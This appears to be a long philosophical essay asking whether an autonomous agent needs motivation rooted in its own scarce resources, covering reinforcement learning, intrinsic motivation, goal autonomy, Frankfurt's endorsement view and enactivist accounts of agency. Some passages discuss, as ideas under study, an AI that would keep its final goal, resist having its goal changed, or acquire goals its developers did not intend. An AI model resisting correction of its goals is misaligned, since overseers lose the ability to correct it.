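# Does an autonomous agent need to care about its own limited resources?

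## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

An autonomous agent, in robotics and artificial intelligence, is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions over time, without a person directing each step. Suppose a delivery robot is at its depot with its battery at 50 per cent and an order to bring a parcel across town within the hour. A short route over a hill would use 40 points of charge. A flat detour would use 25 but might make the parcel late. Recharging first would certainly make it late. Any sensible design makes the robot's choice depend on its battery level. Researchers disagree about what form that dependence has to take, and about whether it has any bearing on the robot being an agent in its own right rather than a capable tool.

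Engineers already build something close to this. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) gives each agent a "motivational signal" calculated from the battery level, as a fraction of the maximum, and the elapsed mission time, as a fraction of the time available. Each quantity has a weight, and the signal alters how the agent learns and decides. The paper compares the battery term to hunger, and the time term to how finding food becomes more urgent the longer an organism goes without it.

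Some researchers think a delivery robot like this still lacks what matters most for autonomy. It delivers because somebody told it to, and a flat battery is a problem only for its owner. *Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025), whose account of agency builds on work from 2005 and 2006, ties autonomy to having goals of one's own, which it says requires internal motivation and a sense of value "for the system". In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin (2026) bases the idea on scarcity. Any disturbance of a system's equilibrium calls for action, action uses up energy, and replacing the energy takes more action, which forms a closed loop. Kolonin concludes that goal-directed activity should be evaluated by "survival energy", the biological or electrical energy a system needs for its outward activity and internal processes. But an activity can depend on energy without being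 judged by energy alone. Every taxi ride burns fuel, for example, yet people also rate rides on other things. So the loop shows that the robot needs energy for everything it does, but not that energy is the measure of how well it does it.

Others reply that the robot needs no such motive. If it has an assigned goal (a goal or reward that a designer or user has set) and a correct estimate of its charge, it will ration the charge sensibly, because a stranded robot can't complete its deliveries. A separate desire to keep its battery full would add nothing useful and might keep the robot at the charger when it should be working.

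### States, actions and rewards

Much of the technical work that bears on this disagreement uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the system is in a state, a summary of whatever matters for its next choice. For the robot that would be its position, the parcel on board, the clock and the charge. It takes an action, the state changes, and a reward arrives in the form of a single number. A policy is the rule that assigns actions to states. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the objective in its standard form:

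$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi(\tau)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy and r_t is the reward at time t. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less. The expectation is taken over every sequence of events τ that the policy might produce. Learning means changing π to increase J.

A delivery robot might receive a reward of 1 for each parcel that arrives on time and 0 otherwise, with no reward for battery charge. With enough training, it can still learn to recharge, because states with an empty battery lead to no further deliveries. Many algorithms store what the robot learns in a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Being at the charger with 90 per cent charge comes to have a higher value than being halfway up the hill with 3 per cent. This concern for charge is instrumental,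 meaning that charge matters only as a means to something else, in this case deliveries. If a designer instead included charge in the reward, the robot would gain by keeping its battery full even on a day with no orders. That is the nearest thing in the formalism to a final concern, which is a concern for something as an end in itself.

A reward is only the nearest thing to caring. It is a signal that shapes behaviour, and it is reasonable to doubt that a number in a training loop amounts to caring about anything. Singh, Lewis and colleagues observe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the source and meaning of rewards make no difference to the theory or its algorithms. The equation above holds whether the reward came from a company, from evolution or from the agent itself.

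### From Harlow's monkeys to machine learning

The claim usually comes in the vocabulary of "intrinsic motivation", and that phrase has a history that fits the claim badly.

Clark Hull's drive theory was one of the two dominant theories of behaviour in experimental psychology in the 1940s. Hull held that all behaviour stems from survival and reproductive needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, a bodily deficit produces a drive, the drive energises behaviour, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever reduced the deficit. Anything else an animal seeks must have become appealing through association with reducing a drive.

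Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, observed monkeys working at mechanical puzzles for hours with no reward. In *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Sidowski and Lindsley report that food, water and sex were neither sufficient nor necessary to start the behaviour. According to the history that Singh and colleagues follow, the term "intrinsically motivated" first appeared in Harlow's 1950 paper on these monkeys. Other studies found similar behaviour. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating. Rats also crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

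Most psychologists concluded that evolution had built in the motive to explore directly. A follower of Hull could argue instead that exploring became rewarding because it had led to food in the past. But children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn this association. Learned rewards also lose their effect unless the animal keeps encountering them together with the original reward, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating behaviour without such pairing.

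Psychologists adopted the term "intrinsic motivation" for behaviour that bodily need could not explain. According to Vansteenkiste, Lens and Deci, the early literature defined intrinsically motivated behaviours as those not energised by physiological drives or their derivatives. The term was therefore meant to exclude motives that arise from the body's shortages.

Later psychology moved the contrast towards a person's reasons for acting. Ryan and Deci's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a "separable outcome". In the usual laboratory test, the experimenter tells a participant that no more work on the task is required, then leaves them alone with the task and some distractions. The more time the participant then spends on the task, the stronger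 their intrinsic motivation counts as being.

Ryan and Deci deny that extrinsic motivation is always unfree. A student who does homework for fear of punishment and a student who does it because she believes it will help her chosen career both want an outcome separate from the work itself, but only the first is merely complying. If Ryan and Deci are right, an agent's motive can be extrinsic and still be its own. They also list deadlines among the things that lowered intrinsic motivation in experiments. A deadline is a shortage of time, so here a shortage weakened the motive that, according to the claim under discussion, shortage should produce. However, other people imposed those deadlines, and Ryan and Deci explain the effect by the feeling of being controlled. A person's own knowledge that life is short may affect motivation differently.

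Computer scientists adopted the term "intrinsic motivation" in the 1990s and 2000s. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first computational version, in 1991, and Andrew Barto and colleagues with the basic link to reinforcement learning, in 2004. They carried over mostly the idea of curiosity, giving a program extra reward for novelty, for improving its predictions or for gaining skill. "Intrinsic" still usually means this in machine learning.

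### Inside, about what, and set by whom

As the word travelled it picked up three different contrasts, and arguments about scarcity tend to slide from one to another.

One contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is where they arise. Belikov calls a reward intrinsic when it is computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. Read literally, this definition includes a reward for battery charge if the robot reads its own gauge. But location does not separate the two kinds of motive well. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals come from inside the animal, including those for food and play. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows reward coming from "the environment", so they redraw it to divide the environment into a part outside the body and a part inside it. Both kinds of motive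 depend on both parts. Harlow's monkeys needed a puzzle in front of them, and the appeal of food depends on how full the stomach is.

Rewards also differ in whether they concern knowledge and skill or bodily resources such as energy, and researchers disagree about which kind to call intrinsic. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, describes extrinsic motivation as assuming "an expert or need" that supervises learning, which would make hunger an extrinsic motivation, like a teacher's instruction. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, an experiment with human adults, likewise gives food and the avoidance of pain as typical extrinsic outcomes. Social robotics tends to use the word the other way. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* reviews work under the heading of intrinsic motivation and finds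 that much of it concerns keeping the robot's internal needs satisfied, with a reward for prediction error as the exception. A roboticist who calls a battery drive intrinsic is therefore following the field's usage, but a reader from machine learning will take the word to mean something else.

The remaining contrast, which matters most for agency, is who set the reward. The word "intrinsic" does little to settle this. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) aims to create a "self-driven" household agent with an "intrinsic value system", but although this system is inside the agent, its designers chose which values it contains. They started from a list of human values, dropped power, tradition and universalism as having no natural place in the daily life of a single agent at home, split security into a physiological and an environmental part, and added a value of their own called enrichment.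 The agent seeks the course of action with the greatest total gain, where each gain is a measured change in the world (cleanliness up by 5 units, say) multiplied by a weight from its "persona".

Evolution can play the designer's role. Singh and colleagues made this precise by separating fitness, the standard by which something outside the agent judges its life, from reward, the signal the agent learns from. They then searched for the reward that produced the most fitness. In one of their simulations, an agent moves through three dead-end corridors looking for a worm, which it can see only when they are on the same square. Each time it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. When rewarded only for eating, the agent averaged about 1 worm, because its learned model could not keep track of where worms might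 be and it got stuck. An agent acting at random averaged about 60. The best reward the search found gave a small weight (0.147) to eating and a large one (0.989) to doing things the agent had not done recently in the same place. With that reward, the agent ate about 409 worms.

That agent gets most of its reward from variety because variety served a purpose outside the agent, but the agent has no access to that reason. So something can be an end for the agent and a means for whoever selected it. Singh and colleagues conclude that "no hard and fast features" separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward computationally, and that the two differ by degree, in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness. Toy worlds with simple learners could not establish that for motivation in general, though the conceptual point does not depend on the size of the world. A designer might find it useful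 to make energy an end in itself for a robot, but that would still be the designer's choice.

The following cases show how the contrasts come apart.

| Motive | Where the signal arises | What it concerns | Who or what set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rat's hunger | Inside the animal | Bodily resources | Evolution |
| A monkey's interest in a puzzle | Inside the animal | Knowledge and skill | Evolution |
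| A bonus for novelty in a game-playing program | Inside the program | Knowledge | Designer |
| A reward for charge, read from the robot's own gauge | Inside the robot | Bodily resources | Designer |
| A reward for each delivery that the operator's server confirms | Outside the robot | The user's task | Designer or user |

The agent did not set the reward itself in any of these cases. An agent that chooses the means to a goal without supervision has full executive autonomy, but it lacks goal autonomy unless it also chooses or generates its goals. Curiosity alone does not give it goal autonomy, at least for those who think an agent's standards must come from its own make-up. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) belongs to a tradition that treats cognition as part of how a living thing keeps itself going. It grants that rewards for learning progress move evaluation closer to the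 agent, but holds that full autonomy, with norms that arise from the agent's own organisation, "remains unrealized".

### Where hunger belongs

Baldassarre offers a detailed way to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motives, and by that distinction a need for energy is clearly extrinsic.

Baldassarre distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic motives mainly by their function. Extrinsic motives help animals acquire material resources and help robots accomplish their users' goals. Intrinsic motives help both acquire knowledge and skills. He also distinguishes the two by mechanism. Hunger works by measuring something in the body, such as blood glucose, whereas a typical intrinsic motive works by measuring what another part of the brain or controller has learned. This second criterion covers only typical cases. Empowerment, for example, measures in bits how far an agent's actions can influence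 what it later observes. It does not measure knowledge, but Baldassarre counts it as intrinsic because it helps the agent acquire skills.

Extrinsic and intrinsic motives can also be told apart by when their benefit comes and how they fade. The benefit of an extrinsic motive comes at once, when the animal eats or the robot completes the user's task, while that of an intrinsic motive comes later, when the agent uses what it learned. Hunger goes away with a meal and returns when blood sugar drops, but curiosity about a particular fact tends to go away for good once the agent knows the fact, unless it forgets.

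Hunger is extrinsic by all these tests, and so is a robot's drive to recharge. That drive serves to obtain a material resource, depends on a measured charge level, brings its benefit when the robot gets the charge, and returns as the battery drains. Baldassarre says explicitly that it doesn't matter for this distinction whether a motive is inside or outside the agent, and that he keeps the misleading word "intrinsic" only because it is traditional.

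"Intrinsic motivation grounded in scarcity" is therefore close to a contradiction in standard usage, though rewording the claim would fix this. Its defenders seem to mean that the motive should be the agent's own and not derive from an assigned goal, which is a claim about where the motive comes from and what it aims at. Clearer terms would be "need-based motivation" for rewards that keep energy or other internal quantities within limits, and "curiosity-type motivation" for rewards for knowledge, skill or control with no task attached. Time fits the hunger pattern less well than energy does, because the minutes before a deadline can't be replenished like a battery, so nothing would relieve a motive to save time the way a meal relieves hunger.

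### The versions of the claim

Setting aside the word "intrinsic" leaves several related claims, which differ in what they require of the agent and what they require it for.

At a minimum, an agent might need information about its resources. The robot's gauge reads 50 per cent, and the robot uses that reading when it makes choices. A stronger requirement is that the agent take into account how much one more unit of charge, time or computation is worth to its goal. The hill route uses 15 percentage points more charge than the detour. If that charge would otherwise power another delivery in the afternoon, the hill is worth taking only when delivering this parcel on time matters more than making that delivery. Extra charge can also be worth nothing. If a technician will fit a fresh battery at one o'clock, a robot that values charge only as a means to its goal will use what is left freely. The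 strongest versions of the claim require a final concern for resources, meaning that the agent values them for their own sake. A robot with a final concern for charge would hold some back even when a fresh battery was coming.

Scarcity can also affect an agent that has none of these. Belikov notes that an agent rewarded for influencing its surroundings may settle into a small area where it can switch among many states indefinitely. He proposes an experiment in which limited resources make such habits unsustainable. This would change the agent's environment but not its reward. The claim that motivation must be "rooted in scarcity" might therefore be only about training conditions, not about what the agent cares about.

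The most modest version of the claim is that an agent needs to care about its own limited resources to manage effort, meaning the time, energy or computation it puts into a task when it could put in less. Baldassarre counts setting the energy behind a behaviour among the basic functions of motivation, along with selecting the behaviour and generating learning signals, though his classification concentrates on those last two. A more ambitious version is that the agent needs to care in order to be generally competent, able to cope across many tasks and surroundings, including ones no designer foresaw. The most ambitious is that it needs to care in order to be an agent in its own right, for which good performance may be neither necessary nor enough.

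The answers may differ from one combination to the next. It is hard for a robot to manage its effort on a long shift without information about its charge, and a price seems a natural way to use that information. It is much more doubtful whether a final concern improves on a good price, but experiments can provide evidence. The same is true of general competence, where the result may depend on how limited the agent is. The corridor agent did far better with an end that its designers did not share. For agency in one's own right, a final concern may well be a more plausible requirement than information or a price. Those who hold the strong view would not take a better gauge or a more accurate price as evidence of such agency, since an obedient tool can have both.

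How strictly we read "need" also matters. A single robot that manages its battery well without any concern for it as an end in itself would refute the claim that such concern is necessary for managing effort. It would not refute the weaker claim that such concern often helps, or the claim about agency, unless that claim was based on performance.

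## Can a goal that someone else set be the agent's own?

Suppose a user tells a software assistant to book him a trip to Lisbon for a three-day conference, for no more than 600 euros. The assistant breaks the job into subgoals: a flight, a hotel near the venue, and a check that his passport is still valid. It looks for a direct flight, finds that the only one costs 450 euros, and drops that subgoal in favour of a connection through Madrid. When the user suggests claiming a student discount he has no right to, it refuses. Nobody spelled out any of these steps, but the trip was the user's idea, and people who think real agency requires goals of one's own count that heavily against the assistant.

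### Executive autonomy and goal autonomy

Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, supplied much of the vocabulary for this complaint. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from someone or something with regard to a particular goal in a particular context. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, add that an agent depends on others if it can't get the resources it needs for a goal without them. The Lisbon assistant chooses the airline without the user but relies on him for the money. This dependence alone doesn't show that the assistant's goals aren't its own, since a person with no money still has goals.

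Castelfranchi considers goal autonomy the full form of autonomy. He describes it at more length in a commentary for Duch, Tan and Franklin's collection *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), where he contrasts a system that follows its own internal motives with one that executes orders and decides only when and how to do so. The second kind has executive autonomy, and the assistant clearly has that. All its subgoals come from working out what the trip requires, and it drops the direct flight for the same reason. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, also place most current AI agents in this category, in which people specify the goals and the systems are free to form subgoals and carry out plans. They add that the general idea of agency doesn't require this limit, because people and other animals also form and modify their end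 goals.

Goal autonomy doesn't rule out working for others. Castelfranchi defines adopting a goal as follows, where x is the agent, y is the other party and p is the state of affairs that y wants:

$$\text{Goal-adopt}(x, y, p) = \text{R-Goal}\big(x,\; p,\; \text{Bel}_x(\text{Goal}_y\, p)\big)$$

In words, x has the goal p because, and only as long as, x believes that y has it. (The R stands for "relativised".) If the user decides to skip the conference, an agent that has adopted his goal loses its reason to keep booking. The agent also has some motive for adopting the goal. Castelfranchi lists altruism, the hope of something in return, and a common goal that neither party can reach alone. A human travel agent who books the same trip for a commission has adopted the goal of getting her client to Lisbon, but the goal of earning a living is her own. The assistant lacks a goal of its own only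 if it has no motive for adopting the user's goal, or if that motive is also adopted from someone else.

It is harder to say whether the assistant's refusal reflects a goal of its own, and the user sees the same refusal either way. If the developer wrote a rule against fraud, the assistant is obeying someone with more authority than the user. If it refuses because of a preference for honesty that shapes everything it does, the refusal looks more like the travel agent's would.

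Castelfranchi wants an agent to have motives of its own, but in the commentary that Duch and colleagues published, he says that resources are means subordinate to goals. Scarcity creates conflicts, he says, but the choice is still between goals. For example, if 600 euros won't cover both a direct flight and a hotel near the venue, a traveller has to choose between arriving rested and staying close by. So someone can hold that autonomy requires goals of one's own and still deny that it requires caring about money, time or energy for their own sake.

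### Coffee cups, robots and motivations

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995), the computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno tried to define precisely the difference between adopting goals and generating them. They define an object as anything with a set of attributes and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals.

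Many things count as agents under these definitions. A cup that holds someone's coffee is an agent because it serves that person's goal, and it becomes an object again when nobody has a use for it. Few things are autonomous, though. Unlike a goal, a motivation doesn't describe a state of the world. Greed doesn't specify anything to achieve, but it may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno need motivations to stop a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never begin, so some agents must generate their own.

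If its only goal is the trip, the Lisbon assistant is an agent in the same sense as the cup, though far more capable. Adding subgoals would not make it autonomous, but refusing a goal might. In *Autonomy*, a later chapter on the same framework, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe say that a non-autonomous agent has no choice about the goals it takes on, whereas an autonomous one takes on another's goal only when doing so serves its own motivations. They represent a motivation as a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is its strength, and b indicates whether that strength is fixed. An autonomous agent favours the goals that best serve its motivations, and drops existing goals when doing so would serve those motivations better.

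Suppose the developer gives the assistant ⟨honesty, 0.9, true⟩ and ⟨thrift, 0.4, false⟩. The assistant refuses the discount because of honesty and drops the direct flight because of thrift. It now has motivations and counts as autonomous, although the developer chose all of those motivations. Even its ability to generate goals is limited, because in this framework an agent retrieves its goals from a store of known ones.

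Luck and d'Inverno's example has the same difficulty. They imagine a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Hunger means keeping its power level up, and achievement means fitting tyres to cars on a production line. When its power runs low, it may replace the goal of fitting tyres with the goal of recharging. They call this robot autonomous because nobody imposes its goals. But somebody must have decided that achievement meant fitting tyres. Luck and colleagues acknowledge that designers can guide an autonomous agent by choosing suitable motivations, and call this "internal imposition".

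The framework describes an agent whose standing preferences produce goals, rank them and sometimes veto them. Engineers can build such an agent, and it differs from a system that can only take orders. The framework does not settle whether the preferences belong to the agent in any deeper sense.

### If evolution set human goals, are they ours?

The argument against the assistant having goals of its own starts from the premise that a goal is an agent's own only if it comes from a motive that nothing outside the agent put there. The user supplied the goal of booking the trip, and the developer supplied any standing preferences. Every subgoal serves one or the other. So none of the assistant's goals are its own, and better planning would only add more steps between the user's wish and the finished booking.

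Much of the argument's appeal comes from how easily the user can change the assistant's goal. If the user had typed "Oslo", the assistant would have worked just as hard to get him there. It seems odd to say that an agent cares where he goes when changing one word would have changed its goal.

But human goals fail the same test, because every human motive, traced back far enough, comes from outside the person. Hunger, fear and attachment to one's children come from evolution. Much of the rest comes from parents, teachers and neighbours, including religions, careers and ideas of a good life. Castelfranchi groups evolution, design and imposition from outside together as sources of inborn or given goals. If an outside origin means that a goal isn't one's own, then people have no goals of their own either. If people do have them, the fact that a developer or user set the assistant's goals doesn't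 show that those goals aren't its own.

Someone could consistently accept that nobody has goals of their own, but they would then have to give up the claim that lacking such goals separates a tool from a real agent.

A better reply is that evolution isn't a person, so hunger was never someone else's goal before it was ours, whereas the trip was the user's goal before the assistant had it. But this reply doesn't cover goals that come from upbringing. Suppose a mother decided before her daughter was born that she would play the violin. If the daughter is now forty and loves the instrument, few people would say that her music still belongs to her mother, though they might if she played only because she feared her mother. So the fact that another person intended a goal can't settle whether it is the agent's own. Some philosophers and biologists look for the difference in the body instead, and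 hold that only a system that keeps itself going can have goals of its own.

### Endorsing a goal and revising it

The violinist's case suggests that a goal's origin matters less than how the agent regards it now. "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is the best-known version of this idea. Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their own desires, and he compares two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving and feels helpless when he does, while the willing addict is content to act on his. The cravings have the same chemical cause, but only the willing addict has made his craving his own. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

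By this standard, a goal from outside can become the agent's own, but the Lisbon assistant may well be a wanton. It pursues the trip, but it may have no attitude toward being the kind of system that pursues whatever users ask for. A statement from the assistant that it was glad to help would prove little, since a developer can train a system to write that whether or not it is true. It would be better evidence if the assistant sometimes withheld its endorsement, for reasons it applied consistently, and then acted differently. Refusing the discount is slight evidence of this kind, though a fixed rule would explain it just as well.

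A goal can be an agent's own even if the agent can't revise it. Most parents couldn't stop loving their children, yet we still regard that love as theirs. Still, the ability to revise a goal on reflection would be good evidence of ownership, and some writers on AI argue that a rational machine could never show it. They reason that the machine would keep its final goal because, judged by that goal, giving it up nearly always looks like a mistake. This argument holds for an agent that judges everything by one fixed standard. But people seem to have several ends and to use some of them to criticise others, as when someone questions his ambition because of his friendships. An artificial agent with several motivations could be built to do the same.

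The harder objection is that a developer could install the endorsement too. An assistant might examine its goals and sincerely approve of them, but only because of how its developer trained it. Frankfurt thought that the way a person came to identify with a desire made no difference. Many people find that hard to accept, because a man brainwashed overnight into loving his job would pass Frankfurt's test. One remedy is to require that the agent did not acquire the goal in a way that bypassed its judgement. But this requirement has to allow for goals acquired in an ordinary childhood, since small children have little judgement to consult. It is also unclear how the requirement would apply to a model that starts training from random numbers, because there is no earlier agent whose judgement the training could bypass.

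I̶n̶ any case, the regress objection does defeat the claim that a goal from outside can *never* be the agent's own.

 It doesn't show that the Lisbon assistant owns its goal, because the assistant may have nothing that amounts to endorsing it.

The objection also leaves some differences between evolution and a designer. Unlike evolution, a designer has purposes and can choose an agent's motives to serve them. The corridor agent's taste for variety falls in between because an automated search found it, but people chose the standard for the search. A more important difference is that people can keep changing the assistant's goals. A user can redirect it at once and a developer can retrain it next month, whereas nobody can rewrite a grown woman's love of music by typing a sentence, and even her mother has to argue with her. If this continuing control is what makes the assistant's goals seem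 borrowed, the problem is how easily others can still replace them, which has no obvious connection to an agent's limited energy or time.

### Where an agent's own goals might come from

Lieberman (2020), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems*, describes an agent that already has internal goals and, when someone gives it another, tries to work out whether and how the new goal fits with them. The assistant might take on the Lisbon trip because it has a standing goal of learning about transport networks, much as the travel agent takes it on to earn a living. Lieberman thinks that machine learning relies too much on extrinsic motivation. He argues that reinforcement learning systems can't explain themselves because they can't use a reward signal to express reasons in terms of their own goals or their users' goals. Including users' goals weakens this as an argument for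 giving agents goals of their own. An assistant that represents the trip as the user's goal can explain the Madrid connection by saying that this route left enough money for the hotel.

Lieberman's picture leaves open where the internal goals come from. One proposal is that complex goals develop from a few simple drives that conflict. An infant, for example, wants to be close to its caregiver and to explore, but can't fully do both. Switching back and forth satisfies neither drive for long. The child then discovers that the caregiver's smile from across the room can stand in for being held, which lets it explore further, and seeking that smile becomes a goal in its own right. Later compromises might include praise, school grades and standing in a community. On this view, a designer could give an artificial agent a few concrete drives and let its later goals develop in the same way.

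Such an agent would have goals that no designer wrote down or could have predicted in detail. This would answer the complaint that its goals merely copy someone's instructions. But a goal can be unpredictable without being the agent's own, and the designer would still have picked the first drives and much of the environment. The starting drives also needn't concern scarce resources. The infant's main drives are closeness and exploration, though they conflict because the infant can't do two things at once.

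### Can an agent be capable without wanting anything?

It may be possible to have the abilities of an agent without any goals of one's own. Planning, knowledge of the situation, the means to act and the goal can come from different sources. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies skill and judgement but tries to act on the patient's wishes. An executor does the same for someone who has died. A route planner finds the way to any address without preferring one to another. If these parts can be fully separated, an assistant could plan a user's trip very well while having no desires about it. People can plan for goals they don't share, as when a locksmith thinks through how a burglar would get in. It is less clear whether developers can train a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals. The human examples don't settle this, because the doctor and the locksmith have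 desires of their own.

Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2023 that ability and wanting are closely linked, at least on long and difficult tasks. He uses "wanting" to describe behaviour, not feelings: a system wants an outcome if it reliably brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. No plan for a long project survives unchanged, so a system that succeeds has to notice what has gone wrong, find a way round it and keep pursuing the same goal. On this view, getting better at long tasks and behaving more as if one wants things are nearly the same thing.

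Critics replied that the argument relies too heavily on its definition. A chess program finds long winning plans, but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. A system that is good at answering "what should I do next to achieve X?" may be just as good at answering the question for Y, so whoever asks the questions controls which goal it pursues. If another program keeps asking about X, the combined system will steer past obstacles towards X, but it doesn't follow that it would resist a change of goal. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention more formally and use the definition to infer from behaviour what reinforcement learning agents and language models intend.

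Soares's sense of wanting helps predict what a system will do, but it leaves open whose goal the system is pursuing. If the assistant rebooks through Paris when an airline strike cancels the Madrid connection, then finds another hotel when the first one closes, it wants in this sense to get the user to Lisbon. So does a travel agent who does the same for her commission, and so would the user if he booked the trip himself. Running short of money would be one more obstacle for each of them. Soares also argues that training may well give a system a goal its developers didn't intend, as evolution left people wanting good meals and friends rather than as many descendants as possible. But the fact that nobody intended a goal doesn't mean that the agent chose it or would endorse it.

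## Why would an agent have to need something in order to act for itself?

Several philosophers and biologists think a bacterium acts for itself, and a delivery robot doesn't, because the bacterium has to keep working to stay alive. If it stops, it dies and its parts break down, whereas the robot can stand on a shelf for a year and go back to its rounds once someone charges it. They can also answer the objection that human goals, like a robot's, come from outside. Evolution may have given the bacterium its appetite for sugar, but the bacterium now stays alive by finding sugar, and on this view that makes the goal its own.

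In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent acts by norms of its own, so that some outcomes count as success or failure for the agent itself, whatever anyone else wants from it.
2. Outcomes can be good or bad for a system only if the system can fail to persist and has to prevent that by its own activity.
3. Organisms meet this condition, because they must keep working to stay alive.
4. Current AI systems don't meet it.
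5. Therefore current AI systems aren't agents in this sense.

The conclusion would follow without the point about organisms, which is meant to make the second premise believable. Organisms are the clearest case of things that can do well or badly, apparently because they must constantly work to stay alive. But even if that is the reason in their case, something else could do well or badly for a different reason.

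### Norms of the agent's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from what they hope is an uncontroversial description, that agency involves "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms". They draw three conditions from it. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual. It must be a source of activity, which makes the tremors of Parkinson's disease a doubtful case, since the movement starts in the body but the person as a whole doesn't drive it. And it must regulate its activity by norms. They define an agent as an organisation that adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They say that a very simple precursor of a living cell could qualify, and that the definition doesn't restrict agency to living things.

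Their case against robots begins with individuality. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot is a more cohesive unit, but an observer still decides what counts as part of it and as its working properly. They follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1968 that people give an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, each observer would need another observer, and the explanation would never end. Some individuals must therefore define themselves.

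The last step is sound, but it doesn't show that *every* agent must define itself. If a person decides what counts as part of the robot, the regress stops with her, because she is an individual in her own right.

There is a similar gap between the uncontroversial description and the first premise. The description mentions "certain goals or norms", and a chess program satisfies it. The premise requires the norms to be the agent's *own*, and the full definition adds that following them must help the agent sustain itself. Anyone who accepts that definition has already accepted most of the conclusion about present-day AI, so a critic can fairly complain that the definition includes what the argument was supposed to prove.

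Defenders reply that looser definitions are useless. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes a thermostat. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that if an observer can ascribe agency wherever he can identify a preferred state, the concept no longer separates agents from anything else. This is a fair objection to definitions that include thermostats, but a definition can be strict without mentioning survival. Luck and d'Inverno required motivations that generate goals, Frankfurt required an attitude towards one's own desires, and most machines fail both tests.

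*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* makes the premise easier to apply by separating the question of whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from the question of whether the standards it uses are its own. A reinforcement learner partly evaluates its own behaviour, because evaluation is part of its ongoing interaction with its surroundings, but the standard it uses is still the designer's.

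Barandiaran and colleagues call their definition a proposal that later evidence may force them to revise. Read that way, it identifies a kind of agency worth naming, but it gives no reason to expect that systems that don't meet it will plan badly or waste battery power.

### How something comes to be at stake

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas contrasts an organism with a stone, which stays the same stone without doing anything. An organism constantly replaces its matter and survives only as long as it keeps doing so. It is free of any particular matter, since it will go on living after the atoms it contains today have left it, but it always needs more. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom" and thought that concern began with it, because an organism's existence depends on what it does next.

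The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the idea a more technical form in the 1970s. They called a living system "autopoietic", or self-producing, because it is a network of processes that makes its own components and boundary. For example, a cell's chemistry builds the membrane that holds that chemistry together.

Self-production is all or nothing, however, as Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in a 2005 paper. A cell with a slow leak is still producing itself, so self-production alone can't explain why the leak is bad for it. Di Paolo added a requirement he called "adaptivity". The system must register whether it is drifting towards the edge of its viability (the range of internal states in which it can keep operating) and change what it does accordingly. A bacterium meets this requirement if it keeps swimming while the sugar around it increases and changes direction more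 often when the sugar thins out. A candle flame also sustains itself, since its heat melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning, and it can go out. But it doesn't meet the requirement, because it does nothing different as the wax runs low.

Barandiaran and Moreno also hold that metabolism can explain where norms come from but can't by itself explain adaptive behaviour. They think such behaviour requires a regulating part that is partly independent of the rest of the system, and that complex movement requires a nervous system. Barandiaran's later *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces a single line of development from self-sustaining protocells to human autonomy, in which goals take the place that equilibrium has in ordinary physical systems.

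None of this makes energy the measure of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues consider the idea that an action belongs to an agent when the agent supplies the energy for it, but they find that it fits a gliding bird poorly. A bird that glides to a chosen branch steers with slight movements of its wings, and the gliding is surely something it does, though the wind supplies most of the energy. This tradition therefore gives less support than one might expect to Kolonin's proposal to judge goal-directed activity by "survival energy".

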